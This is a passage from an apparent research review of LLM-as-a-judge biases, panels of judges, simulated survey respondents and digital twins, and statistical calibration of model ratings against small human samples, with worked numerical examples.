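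These results may partly reflect a loss of clarity, not just prejudice against feelings. A rewrite that rants about the price of a car is probably less clear, and the answers differed only in clarity. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human ratings of the same rewrites could separate the two explanations. An angry tone is also out of place in arithmetic, so we can't use these figures to predict how a judge would treat a warm reply to a frightened patient.

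The 2026 judges were less likely to choose an answer when it came with an invented citation. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was attached to the worse answer and fell to 31% when it was attached to the better one. Some of the invented citations deserved distrust, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about birds leaving the nest. A test with real sources would show whether the judges penalize citations in general.

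For the majority test, the researchers added a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", always naming the assistant with the worse answer. The 2026 judges mostly kept their verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 explained in one case that popularity doesn't measure accuracy. Raising the claimed majority from 60% to 90% lowered the median share of unchanged verdicts only from 93% to 89%. But two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 under this test, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. These two models write no explanation, had extra training and receive the request in a different form. Any of these differences could be responsible, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

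Anyone who knows an LLM judge's weaknesses can also manipulate its verdicts, which matters most when its scores decide a ranking or are used to train another model.

### Does a judge prefer its own writing?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own or its model family's text higher than the text's quality warrants. A strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's may be right, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this choice looks the same as a biased one. A judge's win rate for its own answers therefore can't establish the bias.

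Human ratings would establish how good the answers are, but they are expensive. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as reference judges, and measures self-preference as how much higher a judge rates its own answers than they do. This measure is only as reliable as the reference judges, which may also be biased.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models that read images each captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored all the captions, including their own. The researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale to remove differences in harshness, then checked which judges had given each model's captions unusually high scores. If Gemini's captions are better than the rest, all twelve judges score them highly, and the score Gemini gives itself doesn't stand out.

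All twelve models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. InternVL2.5-8B exceeded that average by 3.02 standard deviations, close to the maximum possible with twelve judges, which means that nearly all the disagreement about its captions came from its own scores. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other LLaVA models, probably because the models share components and training data. These measures are relative, however, so a large deviation can reflect a very small increase in the score when the other eleven judges nearly agree.

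A newer experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found no bias in judges towards their own selections. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did so 30 times. All ten then rated the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The elements were ready-made sentences, so no judge could favour its own writing style. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

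Chae and colleagues found little sign that judges favoured their own selections on average, after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and other models' 3.79, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also rated their own selections higher, while Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models rated their own lower. The adjusted average advantage was 0.003 points when they left out two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. When they included all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they still found no significant average preference, though individual judges varied a good deal.

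Both results can be right, because the bias may depend on a model's own phrasing, which is present in captions but not in story selections. One theory is that judges favour text they find predictable, and another is that they recognise their own output. Chae and colleagues doubt the first, since a model's own choices should have been familiar to it even without its phrasing. They also cite work by Roytburg and colleagues, who traced about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The remainder could still matter in a close contest. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports a pronounced bias in several models that are otherwise good at telling better answers from worse ones.

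### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae and colleagues then told the judges whose work they were reading, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated about equally. The judge scored every selection under two labels, as its own work and as another language model's, with three repetitions per label.

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own" than to those labelled "other", by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Who had really made the selection changed the score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised "own" scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered "other" scores, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

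The effect was smaller and less consistent on full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general bias toward one's own work would have raised all three scores.

Real model names can also influence a judge through their reputations. Chae and colleagues describe a study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging. In Lukassen and colleagues' pairwise test, famous names changed only 1% to 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, perhaps because a shift of a few tenths of a point seldom reverses a clear preference. Such a shift does more harm when a system grades single texts against a pass mark, or when a model reviews a draft that the prompt describes as its own. Evaluators can leave authorship out of the prompt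 with no drawback.

### What the remedies gain

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. Another is to have the judge reason step by step before it decides. Soumik tested each remedy separately, and both together with a five-part rubric, on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows the change in agreement with the human labels, in percentage points.

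| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

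Many of the MT-Bench gains are small enough to be due to chance. Only Claude's two larger gains and the combined gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Swapping lowered every judge's score on LLMBar because conflicting verdicts count as a tie. A tie can be the right verdict on MT-Bench, where people call some pairs a tie, but LLMBar always has a winner, so a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other scores nothing for the pair. The problem is how the two verdicts are combined. With the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders instead, which removes the lean by construction, and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Swapping is still enough for a tester who only wants to know which of two chatbots wins more often, even if no single verdict becomes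 more accurate. In the worked example, it brings the one-sided judge's result back to 50 to 50.

Reasoning has a better record, and it helps with more than one bias. In Soumik's tests it cut the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, which still leaves most of it in place. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the small model Qwen 3 4B with reasoning off and on. Reasoning raised the share of verdicts that held from 83% to 91% when the answers changed places, from 87% to 92% when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, and from 74% to 83% when the worse answer grew longer. Accuracy rose by about 10 points for less than twice the computation. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric without reasoning did better.

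Judges of images show a similar pattern, with one reversal. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) removed or mismatched parts of the material, such as by replacing a photograph with a black rectangle, and checked whether the judge's score fell, as it should. They also checked whether the score held up under harmless changes. On their overall scale from 0 to 1, reasoning raised three Claude 4.5 models by 0.04 to 0.07, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.66 while the ordinary version scored 0.74. Even with reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only about a fifth of the possible amount when the picture was removed.

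### Why a panel of judges can fail

If one judge is biased, several might correct one another. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three err on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels lie between these extremes, and often nearer the second. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the correlation:

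k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited panel is worth at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers.

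The panel beat a judge picked at random, which would be right 67.5% of the time on average. Its best member reached 71.8%, and on the other two tasks the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations combined were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they still outperformed every individual judge.

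Choosing judges from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than giving the same model a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that varying the family, prompt style or training run did not eliminate the shared errors. Using an outside judge is a sensible precaution against self-preference, and Koyama and colleagues reduced favouritism by combining several models' scores, because models differ in what they favour. A panel does little to correct a weakness that all its judges share. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, an emotional rewrite changed a second judge's verdict on 81% of the prompts where it had changed the first judge's, compared with 10% of the prompts where it had not. Human raters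 also share errors, but fewer. By Kohli's measure, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same three tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

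## Repeating surveys and experiments with simulated respondents

To check whether simulated respondents answer as people do, researchers take a survey or experiment that people have already completed and run it again with a language model:

1. They choose a human study and obtain the original answers.
2. They write a profile of each participant, which may be a few demographic facts or the fuller record behind a digital twin.
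3. They give the model one profile at a time, with the original question and answer options. In an experiment, the prompt also includes whatever that participant saw, such as a campaign message.
4. They compare the simulated answers with the human ones. In an experiment, they subtract the average answer of the people who saw no message from the average of those who did. This gives the effect of the message, which they can compare with the simulated effect.

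In 2023, Argyle and colleagues named simulated respondents "silicon samples". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes how they gave GPT-3 detailed backstories and compared its answers with human survey data. The model reproduced the pattern of political attitudes and votes across demographic groups. Dozens of similar studies followed.

### Predicting the results of experiments

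In the best-known success, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to simulate the participants. The simulated effects correlated with the human ones at 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In that version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the same results.

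A correlation shows whether the larger human effects are also the larger simulated ones, but not whether they are the same size. If three messages shift people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the simulated shifts are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1. The effects GPT-4 predicted were systematically too large. The correlation was lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, although expert forecasters did no better on those. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings, and with differences in how demographic groups responded.

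Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, did better with field experiments, predicting the outcomes of 276 of them with 78% accuracy. Their method was less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

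Cui and colleagues simulated 156 randomly chosen experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that, depending on the model, up to 81% of the main effects recurred with the same direction and statistical significance. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was only about 0.5. The share of effects that recurred fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *The AI interviewer* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

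Cui and colleagues also found that the models produced a significant result for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. At these rates, a simulation would support about 16 of the true ones (0.81 × 20) and 66 of the false ones (0.83 × 80). About 20% of the supported hypotheses would be true, the same proportion as before the simulation, so the researcher would have learned nothing from it. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because both rates are the highest that Cui and colleagues found, possibly with different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

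Simulations produce so many significant results partly because simulated answers vary too little. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how far answers typically spread around their average. If a message shifts opinion by 0.2 points and human answers have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same shift is 0.33 standard deviations, and a significance test will detect it more easily. Researchers can also simulate as many respondents as their budget allows, and in a large enough sample even a tiny bias in the model becomes statistically significant.

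### Answers that are too alike

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured this lack of variety in simulated answers from four public datasets. In three of them, the typical spread was between 49% and 63% of the human spread. In the fourth, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 data, it was 99%. GPT-3 had not been trained to act as an assistant, which may be why its answers varied more. However, Ahn and colleagues scored only four political questions from that dataset.

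Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 compared only average answers with human data, not the spread of answers. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, show what such a comparison can miss. They used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. The shoppers said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions.

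The models did best on the choice of brand. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's choices correlated with the shoppers' at 0.96 across brands and promotions, and it chose each brand about as often as they did. The prompt named the promoted brand, which probably made this the easiest question.

Four models answered yes under every promotion when asked whether to buy at all. Their average error was only 4.8 percentage points because about 95% of the shoppers had also said yes. The error alone would suggest that these models performed well, but their answers contain no information about which promotion works better.

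For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. Their baseline pools the shoppers' answers to all 12 promotions and predicts that distribution for each one. The baseline was off by 0.64 packs and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 1.47, even though Gemini's average quantities rose and fell across promotions much as the shoppers' did (correlation 0.77). A shop that used the simulation to plan its stock would misjudge how many customers buy a single pack and how many buy in bulk.

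### Flattened and exaggerated groups

Simulations can make members of a social group too similar to one another and exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. A model that gives every member their group's more common answer will produce support of 100% and 0%. Overall support is still 50% and the overall spread of answers is correct, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100 and all disagreement within them has disappeared.

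The Pew Research Center found errors of this kind when it compared its own polls with surveys of digital twins. The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). In the main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

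*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others; for example, they erased differences in access to services. Overall, giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were least accurate for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Survey researchers already find some of these groups hard to recruit, so accurate simulations would be most useful for them.

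Models may also reproduce what outsiders believe about a group. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that asked models to speak as people with a given identity, including about what it is like to have that identity. The answers tended to be closer to what people outside the group expected members to say than to what members said themselves. In another study, models were less consistent when a persona's opinion clashed with its profile, such as a conservative who favours immigration. Surveys are partly meant to find such people, who are fairly common among real respondents.

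### Twins of real people

Park and colleagues tried to predict the answers of particular individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, gave a model each person's transcript, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, as that person. As noted earlier, the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when they retook the survey.

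That percentage is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her simulation matches 68 of her original answers, the percentage is 68 divided by 80, or 85%. The simulation still gets 32 of her original answers wrong, while she changed 20 of them herself.

Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. The same twins reached 87.7% of the human ceiling, but a simulator can get a score like that without any information about the individual, as the one that always says yes showed.

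Ahn and colleagues tested that possibility with a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average answer other people gave to the same question. They applied it to Toubia's twins, Argyle's silicon samples and two further datasets. One came from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested twins on 19 new studies. The other came from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on answers from past experiments. The table shows accuracy out of 100. Ahn and colleagues calculated accuracy differently across datasets, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

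| Simulated respondents | Model | Average answer of other people |
|---|---|---|
| Toubia's digital twins | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Argyle's silicon samples | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Kolluri's trained model, on new experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The average answer was more accurate every time. On Toubia's data it reached 92.6% of human retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins by Ahn and colleagues' calculation. The baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the question the model has to predict, which someone simulating a survey to avoid running it wouldn't have. But the comparison shows that accuracy close to the human retest is not evidence that a twin resembles its original more than it resembles anyone else.

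To measure that resemblance directly, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average from every answer, which left how far each person differed from the average. Toubia's participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could also estimate how much of this difference was stable. About 61% of the variation persisted, and the other 39% was noise that no model could predict. The twins accounted for 5.3% of the variation, about a twelfth of the stable part.

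Most of the stable variation was specific to the question, and little of it came from a general habit of giving high or low answers. Two people with the same age, politics and personality scores may still differ on whether a particular product is worth its price, and a general profile seldom includes anything about that.

In the *Funhouse Mirrors* data, richer profiles improved GPT-4.1's predictions, but from a very low base. The predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variation between people with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with each person's full survey record. The figure dropped almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants, which shows that the model was using the profiles to some extent. Newer models did no better with the full record, at 2.2% to 3.4%. These included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are both now a generation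 old.

The profiles contain more information than the models extracted. A simple regression used other participants' answers to estimate which parts of a profile mattered for each question. It accounted for 9.0% of the variation in the *Funhouse Mirrors* data and 15.4% in Toubia's. The twins did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions, probably because a person's politics and earlier opinions are more relevant there.

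Training a model on human answers can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the *Funhouse Mirrors* data, training GPT-4.1 this way widened the typical spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the trained model was worse at telling individuals apart, and the error in its average answers rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

Twins may still be useful for estimating averages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, they could reproduce an experiment's average effect while giving little information about which people differed from that average.

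### Memory and prompt wording

When a simulation matches a published study, the model may have inferred how people would respond, or the results may have been in its training data. The accuracy would carry over to a new study only in the first case.

The strongest evidence against memory as the whole explanation comes from studies whose results the model can't have seen. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the correlation stayed high for experiments that hadn't been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. For *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, they registered its predictions for 22 new questions before 1,161 residents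 answered them.

GPT-4.1 ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical predictions based only on the 2025 answers. Its predicted averages were typically off by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but a few were badly wrong. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when the true figure was 37.5%.

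Simulated respondents still seem to do better on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested twins for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. The twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Kolluri and colleagues trained a model whose predictions for unseen studies were, by their own measure, 26% closer to the human distributions than those of the model they started from. But Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested how well the trained model told individuals apart. One version accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the studies used for training and only 0.7% in new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, accounted for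 between 1.5% and 1.8% in both sets.

A good match can also come from the choice of prompt. Moon and colleagues varied whether the models saw the promotion as text or as an image, how the prompt presented the shopper's profile, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Images and structured profiles brought the answers closer to the human distribution, while asking for reasoning consistently moved them further away. Reasoning usually helps LLM judges, but it may hurt here because a model that reasons chooses the purchase that is easiest to justify, and shoppers often don't.

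If a researcher tries 20 prompts and reports the one that best matches the human data, some of that match is luck. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton addressed this by choosing their prompts on one set of scenarios and measuring accuracy on another. Prompt choice can't make predictions about individuals accurate, though. GPT-4.1's 4.4% in the *Funhouse Mirrors* data was already the best result from 23 combinations of model, profile and settings.

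Human results can also be an unreliable benchmark, because many well-known findings in psychology do not recur when researchers repeat the experiment with new people. A simulation that reproduces such a finding may look accurate when it is only repeating the published literature, and a simulation that contradicts the finding may be correct.

### Using simulations to plan human studies

Defenders of the method mostly propose using simulations more modestly, to help researchers decide what to ask real people. A researcher could simulate dozens of versions of an experiment, discard those with confusing instructions, and test the most promising few on humans. Human pilot studies can mislead too, because they are usually small and their results are noisy. An effect that looks impressive in a pilot is often a fluke. Hewitt and colleagues examined using simulations to run pilot tests, choose interventions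 and identify findings that need repeating, and Kolluri and colleagues propose their model for screening hypotheses.

These uses depend on relative predictions, which models handle better than absolute ones. Bafna and colleagues designed the Baltimore study around one such use, choosing which candidate questions to include in a survey. A question is more useful if people's answers to it vary and if it separates groups that the researcher wants to compare. The table shows how well GPT-4.1's ranking of the 22 questions matched the residents' ranking, and how well the rankings from two random halves of the residents matched each other.

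| Questions ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

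The simulation captured differences between city and county about as well as a second sample of residents could have. It was much less useful for finding questions on which people vary. The result for conservatives and liberals is hard to interpret because the two groups barely differed on these local matters, so even the human ranking was mostly noise.

The results for race look better than Ratto's, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can rank questions correctly by the size of a racial gap and still get most of the gaps wrong. GPT-4.1 predicted that Black residents kept their windows open for a much shorter time than White residents, when the real difference was small and in the other direction. Bafna and colleagues' profiles also contained hundreds of earlier answers, which give a model more information than a list of demographic traits does.

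Screening is harder when the effects are small, as they usually are in social science. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Manning and colleagues in which simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. If most of the candidate ideas are wrong, even a slight bias in the model will produce many false leads. The human study can catch these, at the cost of some wasted money. But if the simulation wrongly rejects a good idea, nobody tests it on people and the error goes unnoticed. A lab can estimate how often this happens by also testing a few randomly chosen rejected designs on people. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs publish their simulations' predictions alongside the human results, which would show how far to trust such rankings in each field.

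Stanford University (2025) reported in July that Anthis, one of the method's advocates, expected another year of work to bring substantial improvements. The Baltimore results support some of that optimism when simulations are used to plan a survey. For the final estimates, researchers still need at least a small sample of human answers to correct the simulated ones.

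## When a small human sample makes model answers usable

Researchers who have human and simulated answers to the same questions can use the human answers in two ways. They can check that the two sets match and then rely on the model alone for related questions, which Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". Or they can use the human answers to correct the model's average, which is called statistical calibration. Hullman and colleagues argue that only calibration gives the guarantees needed for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis chosen in advance. Weaker guarantees are enough for exploratory research, such as the idea screening described earlier.

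### Why a good match doesn't carry over

A match between human and simulated answers is evidence about the questions that people answered. To rely on the model for other questions, a researcher must assume that its errors there will be similar. Some proposals extend this assumption far beyond the questions tested. After finding that models behave like people in trust games, one group suggested using them to study human trust in general. Other researchers want to simulate people from the past or groups that are hard to recruit, for whom there may be no human answers to compare with the model's.

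Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, give two conditions for using a model's answers uncorrected. One is that the training data must not contain the test scenarios or others of the same kind. Developers of the largest commercial models usually disclose only the date their training data ends, so a researcher can be sure this condition is met only for studies newer than the model.

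The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even small errors can distort it. Suppose conservatives and liberals both give $50 to a charity on average, and a model predicts $52 for conservatives and $48 for liberals. Each group's average is only $2 off, but the simulation shows a $4 gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression that treated these labels as human labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher could rule out such errors in advance only by knowing how people would answer, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

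### Correcting the model's average

Calibration requires a large set of cases that only the model has rated or answered, and a small calibration sample that both people and the model have. The corrected estimate is:

estimate = model's average on the large set + average of (human − model) on the calibration sample

The second term measures how much too high or too low the model's answers are on average. If both sets of cases come from the same population, the model's average cancels out in expectation and leaves the human average, however biased the model is. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces this logic to the difference estimator, a classical survey method. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it for machine learning in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*.

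Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's conversations human reviewers would pass. An LLM judge passes 80% of 1,000 chats. The judge and the reviewers then both rate another 100 chats, drawn at random from the same source:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The human rating minus the judge's is −1 for 14 chats, +1 for 2 and 0 for the rest, which averages −0.12. The corrected pass rate is therefore 80% − 12% = 68%.

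The corrected rate equals the reviewers' pass rate on the 100 chats only because the judge passed 80% of both the 100 and the 1,000. If the judge had passed 75% of the 1,000, the corrected rate would be 63%, because the 100 chats would seem somewhat better than usual, judging by its ratings.

The benefit of including the judge is greater precision. The two sets of chats are separate, so the variances of the two terms add up:

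variance = Var(model) / N + Var(human − model) / n

Here *N* is the size of the large set and *n* the size of the calibration sample. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between human and judge has a variance of 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, which is its average square (16 disagreements in 100) minus the square of its average. This gives:

0.16 / 1,000 + 0.1456 / 100 ≈ 0.00162

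The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, which is about 4.0 percentage points. For the 100 human ratings alone, the variance is 0.68 × 0.32 / 100 ≈ 0.00218 and the standard error is about 4.7 points. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so the ratio of the two variances, 1.35, means that adding the judge makes 100 human ratings as precise as about 135 would be alone.

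Without the correction, the judge's 80% would have a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the corrected 68%. Having the judge rate more chats would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### Why a mediocre judge saves little

In this example, about 90% of the remaining variance comes from the calibration sample, and having the model judge more chats can't reduce that part. Even with unlimited judged chats, the 100 human ratings would give only as much precision as 149 human ratings alone. A better judge would help much more. If it disagreed with the reviewers on 4 chats instead of 16, passing 3 that they failed and failing 1 that they passed, the 100 ratings would give about as much precision as 359.

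A consistently lenient judge is easy to correct. If a judge scored every answer exactly two points higher than humans did on a ten-point scale, a handful of human ratings would be enough to remove the difference. Only errors that vary from case to case reduce precision.

If the judge is poor enough, the difference between its ratings and the human ratings can vary more than the human ratings do, and the correction then makes the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the judge's contribution to minimise the estimate's variance. The weight is usually between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 154 human ratings alone, up from 135, while still using only 100.

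In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method that researchers have used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction uses the share of good chats that the judge passes and the share of bad chats that it fails. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In the example, it also gives an estimate of 68%, but the standard error by their formula is 6.3 points, so the company would do better to use the 100 human ratings alone.

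### The limit for judges no better than the tested model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction for pass/fail ratings, as long as the calibration cases are a random sample. They also show that the correction can multiply the effective number of human ratings by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ² is about 0.39, so combining the 100 human ratings with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate no more precise than one from 163 human ratings alone.

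Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they are testing. If the judge agrees with the human ratings at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model passes, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human ratings. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the judge agrees with people on 84% of chats and the chatbot passes only 68%, but the judge can't even double the value of the human ratings there.

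To see why the limit arises, suppose a better chatbot passes 90% of its chats and a judge agrees with people 90% of the time. The judge now makes as many errors as there are failures to find. If its errors are split evenly between missed failures and false alarms, then in every 100 chats it catches five of the ten failures and flags five good chats by mistake. Adding its ratings would make the 100 human ratings at most as informative as about 125. As chatbots improve and failures become rarer, a judge has to become more accurate to remain equally useful.

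Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With pass/fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Those judges are out of date, but the limit is mathematical and holds whenever its condition is met. The saving can exceed a factor of two if judging is easier than the task itself, as checking a reply against a rubric may be. If the judge errs half as often as the tested model fails, the limit rises to four. The example meets this condition, with 16 errors and 32 failures, but its actual ceiling is only 1.63.

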